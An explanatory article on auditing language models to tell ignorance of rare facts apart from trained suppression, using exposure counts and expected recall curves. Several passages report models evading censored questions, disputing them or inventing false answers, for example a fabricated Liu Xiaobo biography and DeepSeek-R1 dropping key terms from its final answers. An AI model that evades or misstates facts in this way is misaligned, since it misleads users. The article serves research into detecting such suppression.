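# Telling Ordinary Ignorance of Rare Facts from Trained Suppression in Language Models

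## Why a language model may fail to answer a factual question

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on a very large amount of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and they sometimes fail to answer factual questions. Suppose someone asks a chatbot who was mayor of a small rural municipality in 1987, then asks who Liu Xiaobo was, and the chatbot replies "I don't know" both times. Liu called for an end to single-party rule in China, went to prison for it and won the Nobel Peace Prize. Wikipedia has an article on him in all six official languages of the United Nations.

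The first reply is plausible because perhaps three web pages name that mayor, and the model may not have been trained on any of them. The second is surprising because almost any large collection of web text will mention Liu many times. Since the two replies are identical, an auditor (anyone who tests a model for gaps that its developer may have created on purpose) needs another way to tell ordinary ignorance from trained suppression.

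An *abstention* is any response that gives no answer. It is a *refusal* if the model declines without saying that it lacks the knowledge, and *professed ignorance* if the model says that it does not know. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024), a taxonomy of refusals, similarly separates cases where the model is unable to comply, for instance because an event came after its training text, from cases where a rule forbids it. The wording of a reply does not reliably show which case applies. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) studied what 14 models wrote about 2,371 political figures, and some models replied that they did not know the person. That could be true, but models often make something up when they lack a fact, so such a reply may instead come from training to be more careful about certain people.

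### How a model picks up facts

Training has two main stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model processes large amounts of text and adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to predict each next word a little better. If many pages state that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a model that gives "Canberra" a high probability after "the capital of Australia is" makes fewer errors, so training adjusts the parameters to raise that probability. The model learns the fact as a by-product of predicting text. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that the objective rewards a plausible continuation, whether or not it is true, and that when the model has no fact to draw on, the most probable continuation is still a fluent and confident-looking answer.

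A language model usually retains little from seeing a sentence once in training. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted fictional facts into pretraining and tracked them. Knowledge of a fact built up through many small updates, which faded unless the fact appeared again. What a model can recall therefore depends heavily on *exposure*, the amount of text about a subject or fact in its training data. A few subjects fill millions of pages, while very many others, known as the *long tail*, appear rarely.

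A model fresh from pretraining does little except continue text. Developers then put it through *post-training*, using example conversations and ratings of its answers to shape how it answers and what it declines. They can train it to say "I don't know" to questions it does not reliably get right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests of language models instead reward guessing, because they penalise admissions of uncertainty. How readily a model abstains therefore depends on how its developer trained it, and varies between models.

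### Eight ways an answer goes missing

The fact may have been absent from the training text. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) gives the medical example of "ontology deserts", which are groups of terms that exist in a formal biomedical vocabulary but rarely appear in biomedical writing. Similarly, a mayor's name that survives only in a paper ledger would not be in the training text.

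A model may also fail because the fact appeared in its training data too rarely for the model to encode it. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* using invented facts, such as a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles. They mixed short paraphrases of each fact into the pretraining text of a small model (360 million parameters), then tested it with four-option questions. With no exposures, the model scored around chance. Accuracy rose steeply up to about 300 exposures and levelled off near 1,000.

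Those numbers come from one small model and change with model size. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) repeatedly withheld a rare task from simple networks for long stretches of training and then brought it back. The small networks learned a little each time the task reappeared, then lost it as updates from common tasks overwrote it, while the larger ones kept what they had learned and added to it. These were regression problems, which are very different from recalling facts, though language models of up to 4 billion parameters showed a similar pattern with invented tasks. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked facts through pretraining and found that models learned and forgot them throughout, in a pattern that frequency alone did not explain.

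Third, the model may have encoded the fact but fail to recall it. A fact is *encoded* if the model can reproduce it in at least one favourable context, such as the paragraph in which it originally appeared, even if the model cannot answer a plain question about it.

A model may also fail to answer because of general caution. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude that is on by default and makes the model say it has too little information to answer. In Anthropic's example, the name of the basketball player Michael Jordan activates a feature that switches the circuit off, but the unknown name Michael Batkin does not, so Claude declines. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model asserted that Batkin plays chess. If the circuit switches off because a name is familiar, the model will decline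 most often on obscure subjects, including some where it has learned the fact in question.

Post-training can also teach a model to avoid a subject, even if the model has encoded a lot about it. DeepSeek's V2.5 model responded to a request for information on Liu Xiaobo with an apology and a line about being "helpful and harmless". Alibaba's Qwen3 models often state falsehoods on subjects censored in China but occasionally answer correctly. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) infer from this that the models have the knowledge.

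*Unlearning* is an attempt to take a fact out after the model has learned it. The developer picks a portion F of the training data D and wants a model like one that had trained on D without F. Retraining from scratch costs too much, so practical methods adjust the existing parameters to minimise

L_forget + λ × L_retain

The first term falls as the model loses the targeted material, the second falls as it does better on everything else, and λ sets the balance between them. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) applies the method to make a model lose its knowledge of a list of named entities and keep the rest. According to *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026), such training may change how the model retrieves a fact without removing the fact, so that a paraphrased or adversarial question brings it back. *Position* (2026) reserves the term "unlearning"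 for methods that aim to match the retrained model. By that definition, a method that deliberately preserves an ability the model learned from F may be useful suppression or editing, but it is not unlearning.

Developers can filter text on a subject out of the training data. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to ensure that their training data is lawful. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, quote the regulator's report that one company, BaiChuan, had dropped "questionable data sources" and set strict standards for collecting web text. They also describe how decades of online censorship have left some kinds of material, such as accounts of collective protest, largely missing from the Chinese web, so training data can lack this material even if no AI developer intends it.

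Last, a filter outside the model may block an answer the model would otherwise give. Many services run a separate program that checks the question, the draft answer or both. Noels and colleagues treat an error message, or the same canned sentence in reply to many different questions, as a sign of such a filter, and a refusal whose wording varies as a sign of post-training. For example, *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's API returned only the error "Content Exists Risk" for four of 646 politically sensitive topics. More than one of these causes can also apply at once. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) describes developers combining safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring, so that one can catch what another misses.

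### Three factors in a correct answer

For a user to see a correct answer, the model must have encoded the fact, the question must bring it out, and the answer must reach the screen. The probabilities multiply:

**P(correct) = P(encoded) × P(recalled if encoded) × P(stated if recalled)**

The formula ignores lucky guesses, which matter for yes-or-no questions and hardly at all for a mayor's name.

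The first two factors, whether a model has encoded a fact and whether it can recall it, depend on exposure in training. Accuracy on a question rises with the number of training documents that contain the relevant entity, a finding that *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) traces to Kandpal and colleagues (2023). In recent large models, failed recall causes more errors than missing encoding. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Gemini-3-Pro encodes 94.5 per cent of facts from little-read Wikipedia pages and 99.5 per cent of facts from much-read ones. Of the facts it encodes, it can directly recall 63.3 per cent from little-read pages and 84.6 per cent from much-read ones.

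Post-training and outside filters act on the third factor. Only some of the eight causes are *suppression*, which means training or filtering intended to stop a model from giving information on a subject.

| Cause | Factor it lowers | Suppression? |
|---|---|---|
| Fact absent from the training text | Encoded | No |
| Fact too rare to encode | Encoded | No |
| Fact encoded, but the question does not bring it out | Recalled | No |
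| General caution about uncertain answers | Stated, mostly for rare facts | No |
| Post-training to avoid the subject | Stated | Yes |
| Unlearning | Encoded in principle, often only recalled in practice | Yes |
| Filtering of the training text | Encoded | Yes, if the filter targeted the subject |
| Filter outside the model | Stated | Yes, if the filter targets the subject |

Suppression has to be deliberate, but its purpose can be benign, as when a developer trains a model never to give out a private person's home address. A spam filter that happens to remove most pages about a village doesn't count. Nor does the removal of pages from the Chinese web over many years, at least as far as the model's developer is concerned, because the censors had human readers in mind. These cases can look identical to an outside observer. Noels and colleagues concede that intent is often impossible to assess,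 so they use the word "censorship" without requiring it to be deliberate.

Suppose the model has a 50 per cent chance of having encoded the mayor's name, a 50 per cent chance of recalling it if so, and states what it recalls about such obscure matters 40 per cent of the time. It would then answer correctly 10 per cent of the time. For a question about Liu, the first two figures might be 98 and 90 per cent, and post-training might cut the third to 11 per cent. The model would again answer correctly about 10 per cent of the time, so an auditor who looks only at the rate of correct answers could not tell the two cases apart.

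Measuring the third factor alone is not enough to identify suppression, because general caution also lowers it, most strongly where exposure is low. Liu is an easy case because he is famous. A provincial labour organiser who appears on only a dozen web pages would score badly on all three factors even if the model had not been trained to avoid him, and such training would lower his scores further.

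Examining a model's internal activity also does not settle whether it lacks an answer or has been trained to withhold one. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 213 sets of four prompts: a question with no knowable answer, a question that safety or policy rules forbid, and a harmless near-copy of each. For each kind of refusal, the study measured how the model's internal activity shifted, on average, from the harmless copy to the refused prompt. On a scale where 1 means that the two shifts point the same way and 0 that they are unrelated, their similarity peaked at between 0.70 and 0.79 in six models. Both kinds of refusal begin in much the same way, and the differences emerge mainly in the later layers of the network. Those differences might one day help an auditor, but the study's unanswerable questions concerned fictional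 or otherwise unsupported things. A question about a real mayor about whom the model has learned only a little could produce different activity.

### What an audit compares

An auditor can address this difficulty by working out in advance how often a model should fail on a subject, given how much training text covered it. The auditor estimates this exposure for the suspect subject, and uses questions on unsuspected subjects to fit an *expected recall curve*, which gives the probability of a correct answer at each level of exposure for that model and type of question. If the curve predicts 80 per cent correct on the suspect questions and the model gets 10 per cent, the difference is an *unexplained gap*, which is a reason to look further but proves nothing by itself. The auditor then looks for a context in which the model does produce the missing fact. If there is one, the fact survived training,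 and suspicion moves to the second and third factors. If none is found, filtered training data, thorough unlearning and a bad estimate of exposure all remain possible.

The comparison has to count correct answers, because counting refusals would miss some of the suppression. Pan and Xu found three patterns in the completely inaccurate answers they collected. Some disputed the question, as when a Chinese model replied that no official information identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Others left out the main point, as when a question about internet censorship drew an answer about managing the internet "in accordance with the law". Others were fabrications, such as the claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. A model can also evade the question entirely. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and on 72 of the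 646 topics in the study by Qiu and colleagues, the reasoning contained key terms from the question but the final answer contained none of them. This did not happen on any of the 20 non-sensitive topics they used for comparison.

Researchers disagree about whether fabricated answers are evidence of censorship. Pan and Xu count a completely inaccurate answer as a signal of censorship. Noels and colleagues leave made-up answers out of their count of refusals because they consider a provider unlikely to steer its model into hallucinating. Counting fabrications can mistake ordinary ignorance for suppression, while excluding them can miss suppression that produces false answers. An auditor can use a false biography of Liu as evidence only by also measuring how often the same model invents biographies for people with about as much written about them.

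## Estimating how much training text covered a subject

To find people with about as much training text about them as Liu Xiaobo, an auditor has to estimate each person's exposure. If the developer has published the model's training text, the auditor can count the documents or passages that mention a subject or state a fact. This count is the *corpus frequency* of the subject or fact. Most developers keep their training text private, so auditors usually rely on a stand-in. The most common is *popularity*, meaning public attention to a subject, which can be measured by, for example, how often people open its Wikipedia page.

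Counting the training text that covers a subject is more accurate than estimating the amount from proxies, but it is possible for only a few models. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training text of its OLMo models. DeepSeek and Alibaba let anyone download many of their models but not the training text, so an auditor who suspects suppression in one of those models has to use proxies.

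### Counting mentions in an open corpus

A plain search for a name misses some mentions and picks up false ones. The Wikipedia article on the American footballer Josh Allen calls his team "the Buffalo Bills", "Buffalo" and "the team", and also uses "Buffalo" for the city. The *LMEnt* suite handles such cases with a copy of English Wikipedia in which every mention is labelled, and a search index over that copy. The copy contains 3.6 billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words). The suite also includes 12 small models trained only on this copy, so a count of mentions in it covers all the text they learned from.

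Counting how often a subject is mentioned starts with listing its names. Wikidata, a free database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia, gives each subject an identifier and lists its aliases. Those for Buffalo, New York, include "Buffalo, NY", "The Queen City" and "City of Light". Many aliases also refer to something else, so they need checking. In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products in OLMo's training text. They used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States of America.

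The next step is to link each mention to the right subject. *LMEnt* draws on three sources:

- Hyperlinks, which Wikipedia's editors added by hand. These are the most reliable, but editors usually link only the first mention in an article.
- An entity-linking program, which compares the words around a name with descriptions of the subjects it might refer to, and gives each a confidence score. It linked one "Buffalo" in the Josh Allen article to the city with a score of 0.98.
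- A coreference program, which groups phrases such as "the team" and "their" with the name they stand for.

A mention counts if it carries a hyperlink or if either program gives it a score of at least 0.6.

The last step is to count the passages that mention both the subject and the answer. Most passages about France don't give its capital, so the number of passages about France is a poor measure of how often that fact appeared in training. The researchers compared several counts with the accuracy of their largest model (1 billion parameters) on a standard set of questions. The number of passages containing both subject and answer predicted accuracy better than the number containing either alone, and better than page views. The same held for models trained on much more than Wikipedia. The count is an approximation, because a passage can mention France and Paris without stating that Paris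 is the capital.

To test the linking, the researchers retrieved passages for 1,000 subjects and had another language model judge whether each passage concerned its subject. The share that did, called *precision*, stayed above 97 per cent however many passages they retrieved. It fell to 84 per cent for a case-sensitive search on the standard name, and to 27 per cent for a search that ignored capitals and included aliases. On 66.3 to 80.4 per cent of subjects, depending on which string search it was compared with, *LMEnt* also found more correct passages. Adding aliases to a string search made it worse overall, because the false matches outweighed the extra correct ones.

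An auditor can't easily run the same process on a large web corpus. Labelling Wikipedia took five days on eight high-end processors, and OLMo's training text is about 2,000 times as long. The wider web also lacks Wikipedia's links, though the researchers found that entity linking still worked reasonably well by itself. For corpora of trillions of tokens, the practical choice is usually to run a string search for carefully chosen names and check a sample of the results.

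### Tools for searching open corpora

Several free tools make such searches fast. Infini-gram sorts every position in a corpus by the text that follows it. This puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the program can count them without reading the whole corpus. Mozafari and colleagues used it on OLMo's 7.4 trillion tokens. Building the index took 16 large machines seven days, and the project needed about 100 terabytes of storage.

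An auditor without that hardware can use an existing index. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a compressed index that takes up less than half the space of the text. They indexed 46 terabytes: two open training corpora, the Pile and DCLM-baseline, and three copies of the web that the organisation Common Crawl collected between January and March 2025. Anyone can query the index through a web page or a program to count a phrase or retrieve the documents that contain it.

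An exact search for "Liu won the Nobel Peace Prize" misses paraphrases such as "the Nobel committee gave its peace award to Liu". *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) partly solves this with a search that allows words to be substituted, added or removed. A search usually takes less than 0.3 seconds on a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, and an online demonstration covers seven languages. But looser matching can also return false matches. The tool gives "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of about 0.62, so an auditor counting pages that credit an athlete with a gold medal could also count pages about bronze medals.

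*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) traces a model's output back to matching documents in the training text, which could help an auditor find out whether a strange answer repeats something in the corpus. However, it finds only word-for-word matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source of longer code snippets first after their variables were renamed.

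These tools are useful even when the suspect model's training text is private. Most developers train on some version of the public web, so a subject's count in Common Crawl roughly indicates how much text about it was available to them.

### Stand-ins for a private corpus

Mozafari and colleagues tested page views most directly, because they could compare them with actual counts of mentions in OLMo's training text. For each of the five kinds of subject, they took a random sample of 5,000 and kept the 200 with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most. They then measured how closely the ranking by page views matched the ranking by mentions, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The average was 0.755, but it was only 0.10 among the rarest subjects and practically zero for the rarest people.

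Part of this drop occurs because a correlation shrinks in any group whose members differ little from each other, and because leaving out the middle of the range inflated the overall figure. Even so, an auditor can't use page views to tell which of two village mayors has more text about him, though they are good enough to separate a Nobel laureate from a village mayor.

The dates of the page views and the training text also have to match. The researchers stopped counting page views in December 2024, when OLMo's training text ends, because a subject can become popular later, as in their example of Greenland.

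Other comparisons give a wide range of results. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) measured the probability that 22 models assigned to each subject's name, as a sign of how familiar it was. The correlation with page views ranged from 0.51 to 0.85 and averaged 0.70. One of DeepSeek's models was also at 0.70. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), page views correlated at only 0.335 with the number of times a name appeared in 200,000 Wikipedia articles. That sample is much smaller than a training corpus, which probably explains some of the difference, but the low correlation is still a reason not to substitute one measure for another.

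**Language editions.** Another common measure is the number of languages in which Wikipedia has an article on the subject. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) compared this measure with page views. To estimate undisclosed model sizes from how many rare facts models could recall, Li asked 201 models 1,400 questions of varying obscurity. Li then calculated each question's *recognition rate*, the share of models that answered it correctly.

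For 557 questions about subjects such as universities, journals, bridges and towns, the number of Wikipedia language editions correlated with recognition at r = 0.502. English page views correlated much more strongly, at r = 0.774, but Li had them for only 78 questions, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.85. When Li used both measures together, language editions added nothing. Li's explanation is that language editions show how widely Wikipedia covers a subject, while English page views track how much people write about it in English, the language of much of the training text.

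**Wikidata statements.** The number of facts that Wikidata records about a subject is easy to collect, but researchers mostly use it as a filter. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) included only subjects with at least ten statements and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined the number of statements with page views, links, references, article length and entries in other databases into a single score, using machine learning to set the weights. An auditor who builds such a score should set the weights using only subjects not suspected of being suppressed. Otherwise the suspect model's poor answers on suppressed subjects would influence the weights, and the score would hide some of the suppression.

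For scholars, the obvious measures of coverage are citations and the h-index, the largest number h such that the person has h papers with at least h citations each. Li tested both on 345 computer scientists. To show recognition, the models had to name each person's field and one piece of evidence, such as a paper or a co-author. The two measures together explained only about 35 per cent of the variation in recognition.

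Citation counts were much better for ruling out high recognition than for predicting it. No researcher with fewer than 50 citations had a recognition rate above 15 per cent, but many with more than 10,000 were below 25 per cent. Dan Suciu, for example, had 24,000 citations and a rate of 18 per cent. Every model recognised Tri Dao, who had about 3,000, because his name is associated with FlashAttention, a method that programmers constantly use and write about. The number of works someone has published is probably even less reliable, since Li noticed that models often failed to recognise people whose citations were spread over many minor papers.

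Li concludes that recognition depends on how many documents state the particular fact and connect it to the name in the question. This is an interpretation, because Li didn't count those documents, but it agrees with the findings of *LMEnt*, which did count such documents.

Another option is to prompt a model to compare subjects. Mozafari and colleagues repeatedly prompted OLMo to pick the more popular of two subjects, then turned its answers into a ranking. With the larger of two models, this ranking matched the real counts slightly better than page views did overall (0.795) and clearly better among the rarest subjects (0.31, which is still weak). An auditor shouldn't use the suspect model for this, because training it to avoid a subject may also have changed how it ranks that subject.

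### Errors that look like suppression

A poor estimate of exposure can leave a gap in a model's knowledge unexplained even when nobody has suppressed anything. Shared names are one cause. Li found that models recognised researchers with common East Asian surnames 22.6 per cent of the time, against 44.6 per cent for researchers with distinctive names, after allowing for citations. Other differences between the two groups may explain part of this gap. Still, an auditor who compares Chinese dissidents with European politicians could find a gap this large without any censorship.

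Shared names also distort the exposure estimate. A string search counts everyone with the same name, so it overstates exposure for people whose common names also make them harder for the model to identify. The same error occurs in databases. One researcher in Li's sample was credited with 46,000 citations that belonged to a namesake in another field, which made a recognition rate of only 6 per cent look very suspicious.

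The type of fact also matters. Thousands of pages name a famous bridge, but few of them say when it opened. Li's figures show how the difference grows as subjects become better known:

| Wikipedia language editions | Models that knew the name | Models that knew the founding or opening year |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 30% | 26% |
| 6–15 | 61% | 53% |
| 16 or more | 73% | 47% |

An auditor who fits a curve to questions about names will therefore expect too much of a model when asking it when a famous organisation was founded. Models are also prone to making up years, because any four-digit number in the right range is a plausible answer. Between 37 and 47 per cent of the answers to Li's year questions were wrong, with the rest either correct or withheld, compared with less than 1 per cent for capitals.

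Li predicted recognition from the number of language editions, and the errors differed between domains. Models recognised the founding years of journals more often than predicted, by 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the founding years of places less often, by 0.31. Every citation of an article repeats the journal's name next to a date, whereas a town's founding year usually appears once, in the history section of its Wikipedia page. If a curve fitted to all domains predicted 50 per cent correct on the founding years of some towns, Li's average shortfall would lower the result to 19 per cent, and an auditor might mistake the gap for trained suppression.

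People may need separate treatment for another reason. Giordano and Razniewski asked models to list every fact they knew about a subject. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for no more than 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. The researchers suspect that safety training has made the model hold back facts about people in general. If so, anyone who compared an activist with a bridge would mistake this general caution for political suppression.

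Finally, the answer key may be wrong. When Li checked the Wikidata questions, only 25 per cent of the recorded headquarters of organisations were correct, compared with about 95 per cent of founding years. The headquarters were often wrong because the organisation had moved. Some of the questions that had seemed hardest became easier once Li corrected the answers, because models had already been answering them correctly. Li also found disputed places, such as a cape in Crimea, for which Wikidata lists one country and a model might reasonably name another. A political audit is likely to contain many such questions.

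### When censorship has already changed the text

Even a perfect count can mislead an auditor, because censorship may have reduced the text before anyone counted it. Suppose the training corpus would have had 20,000 passages about a protest, but websites deleted most of them years ago and only 200 remain. A curve based on the 200 predicts that the model will answer 30 per cent of questions about the protest correctly, and it does, so there is no unexplained gap. The auditor can fairly say that there is no sign that the developer suppressed the subject, but would be wrong to say that censorship has had no effect on what the model knows.

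Training data can contain material that the state wrote or selected, in addition to reflecting the gaps in the Chinese web that Pan and Xu describe. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for passages that match Chinese state-coordinated media. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64 per cent. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24 per cent.

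Training text can mention a political subject often but rarely state the fact in question, which is another reason to count passages that contain the answer. Content differs even between encyclopedias. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) trained simple language-processing models on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia subject to censorship, and on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China regularly blocks. The two sets of models associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom, collective action and events in Chinese history.

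An auditor can spot this problem by comparing the count with one from a source the censor doesn't control. If a subject has a long article and many readers on Chinese Wikipedia but hardly appears on the Chinese web, someone may have removed the text. Chinese Wikipedia's page views may understate interest, because the block keeps away many of the readers who would be most interested. For other countries, *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) provides 118 million state-media articles, collected partly to measure how much state media ends up in training data.

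### When a model trained on different text

A subject's worldwide popularity is a poor guide to how much text about it a model was trained on if the developer chose the training text by other criteria. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model meant to serve European languages more equally. Its developers tried to keep out Russian state propaganda by blocking certain websites in every language and filtering Russian-language text by topic. An auditor who counted Russian pages on the open web would overestimate how much text on those topics the model was trained on.

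The same developers describe a case of the opposite error, where popularity underestimates a model's exposure to a subject. In 2024 a French government agency exposed a network of more than 190 pro-Russian websites. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently intended more for language models' training data than for human readers. Pages like these can greatly increase a model's exposure to a subject without increasing the page views used to measure its popularity.

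If a developer deliberately removed text about a subject, a count in the filtered corpus will be low and will predict that the model knows little. Only a count from before the filtering, or a measure of popularity, will reveal a gap between expected and actual knowledge. An auditor with access to both versions of the corpus should therefore count in both. The filtered count helps show whether the model knows less than its training text would predict, and the difference between the counts shows how much text the developer removed.

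### Choosing and checking a measure

An auditor can put all this into practice as follows.

1. For each question, write down the subject's Wikidata identifier, the aliases that refer to nobody else and the exact answer. Check the answer against a second source.
2. If the training text is open, count the passages that contain both subject and answer. Read a random sample of about 100 and reduce the count by the share of false matches. If 84 of the 100 are correct, for instance, a count of 500 becomes 420.
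3. If the training text is private, use page views up to the date when the training text ends. As a second measure, count passages with both subject and answer in a public web crawl from before that date.
4. Put the rarest subjects together in one broad group, since no available stand-in can rank them reliably.
5. Choose *control questions*, which are questions on unsuspected subjects that match the suspect ones in exposure, domain and question type. If the suspect subjects are people with common names, the controls should be too.
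6. Repeat the analysis with the second measure. If a gap appears with only one of the two, find out why before treating it as evidence. A subject with many page views but few passages may point to filtering or upstream censorship, or the auditor may just have searched for the wrong spelling.

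## Fitting the curve of expected recall

An auditor uses the expected recall curve to convert each subject's exposure estimate into how often a model should answer questions about that subject. Research since 2022 has established the curve's general shape, but its height and steepness vary so much between models that auditors have to fit a new curve for each model they test.

### Early measurements

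Two large-scale studies from late 2022 measured the link between exposure and recall. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of which city the poet Dante was born in. The largest model they tested, BLOOM-176B (176 billion parameters), answered 25 per cent of quiz questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both, and more than 55 per cent when about 10,000 did.

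The counts were rough. Only a third of the 300 matching documents the researchers checked contained enough information to answer the question. The trend was still clear, but it might have arisen because questions about rare facts are harder. To test this, they looked at how well people did when they could read the relevant Wikipedia text. People did best on the questions with the fewest matching documents, where the models did worst.

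The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then trained another after deleting every document that matched a sample of the quiz questions, about 30 per cent of the training text. Accuracy fell a lot on questions that originally had many matching documents, but hardly at all on those that had few, because the first model rarely answered those correctly anyway. A developer who filters a subject out of the training text does much the same thing, so an auditor should expect filtering to reduce accuracy noticeably only where the subject was originally well covered.

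In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) measured popularity by Wikipedia page views instead of document counts. They wrote roughly 14,000 questions of 16 types, such as who directed a film or which country a place is in, and tested ten models on them. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a version of GPT-3 scored 19 per cent and two much smaller models scored 15 and 16 per cent, so the extra size had mostly helped with popular subjects.

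Some of those correct answers were probably guesses. Models tended to fall back on the most common answer, such as "red" for a question about colour. Accuracy on film directors rose steadily with popularity, but accuracy on countries was high for both obscure and famous subjects, because models can often guess the country from the subject's name. A curve fitted to questions about countries would therefore be nearly flat, and an auditor who applied it to film directors would expect far too many correct answers on obscure films.

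### A formula for model size and exposure

*Predictable Confabulations* combines model size and exposure in one formula:

**quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)**

Quality is a score from 0 to 1 for how accurately a model recalls scholarly references on a topic. P is the number of parameters in billions. With the full number of parameters, the formula would give almost exactly 1 for every model. S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, and stands in for exposure. The *sigmoid* function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 when z is 0 and approaches 1 as z rises and 0 as z falls.

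For a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with a million works, the size term is 1.48 × 1.845 = 2.73 and the topic term is 0.46 × 6 = 2.76. Subtracting 5.19 from their sum leaves 0.30, and σ(0.30) is 0.57. Other combinations work the same way:

| Parameters | Topic with 1,000 works | Topic with 1,000,000 works |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.51 | 0.81 |

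Size matters much more than exposure in this formula. Ten times as many parameters add 1.48 to z, while ten times as many works add 0.46. A topic would need about 1,650 times as many works to raise z as much as a tenfold increase in model size does.

To fit the formula, the researchers prompted 16 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. This gave 384 combinations of model and topic, and 3,661 references after the researchers removed duplicates. A program called SourceVerify scored each reference by comparing its title, authors, year, venue and identifier with scholarly databases, adding points for details that matched and subtracting points for those that were wrong. The researchers multiplied this score by a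 rating of the reference's relevance to the topic.

The lead author co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four authors organised a check of the program against human reviewers. The program agreed with 94.4 per cent of 301 human ratings. In every disagreement, it had failed to confirm a real reference, and it never accepted a fabricated one.

The formula's R² is 0.599, so size and topic together account for about 60 per cent of the variation in quality. Size alone accounts for 42 per cent, and topic adds another 18.

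The researchers explain the curve in terms of signal and noise. A network stores many more facts than it has separate places to put them, so the facts overlap and interfere with each other. More text about a fact strengthens its signal, and more parameters reduce the interference. The model recalls the fact when the signal is stronger than the interference. The results fit this account, but the researchers say other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

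The curve has a floor, a ramp and a ceiling. At the floor, models mostly fill in templates. Eight of the nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B were the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. On the ramp, quality rises steadily with both size and exposure, and larger models recall more obscure work. The real papers that Llama 3.1 8B recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. At the ceiling, further increases make little difference. The largest closed models in a wider set of 38 scored between 0.76 and 0.81, but DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 0.847, so the ceiling may be higher.

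An auditor can't apply this formula directly to questions about dissidents. It covers only scholarly references in English, which have a fixed format and may be unusually common in training text. The quality score gives partial credit for a real paper with a wrong date, so a score of 0.57 does not mean a 57 per cent chance of a correct answer. The study is also observational, since the researchers compared existing models and did not vary the amount of training text. They treated all 384 results as independent when calculating the uncertainty, although each model supplied 24 of them and each topic 16. They acknowledge that the real uncertainty is larger.

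The formula's predictions for individual topics are often well off. The standard deviation of its errors was 0.18 in the middle third of predictions and 0.20 in the top third, so it is not unusual for a model to score 0.2 below the prediction on one topic. A gap is worth investigating only if it is much larger than that or consistent across many questions.

### Refitting the curve for one model

Models of the same size can differ greatly in recall. In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B had an average quality of 0.322, while Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, with its reasoning mode off, had 0.054. For a topic with 40,000 works, near the middle of the study's range, the formula predicts about 0.15 for any 8B model. An auditor who relied on the formula would find that Qwen3 8B fell short on most topics, and might conclude that Alibaba had suppressed information even on topics such as mobile banking and malaria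 prevention.

Post-training can also move the whole curve. In Li's test of factual recall, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 72.6 per cent of questions correctly, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, answered only 51.1 per cent correctly. On one set of obscure questions, the newer model refused 85 per cent of the time and the older one 15 per cent. Li suspects that most of the difference comes from a more cautious refusal policy. A curve based on size or on the older model would make it look as if Claude Sonnet 4's developer had suppressed a wide range of harmless facts.

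Release date seems to matter much less. Li compared 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found no clear improvement in factual recall over time after accounting for size. So the release of newer models does not make an existing model's curve out of date, but changes to that model's post-training do.

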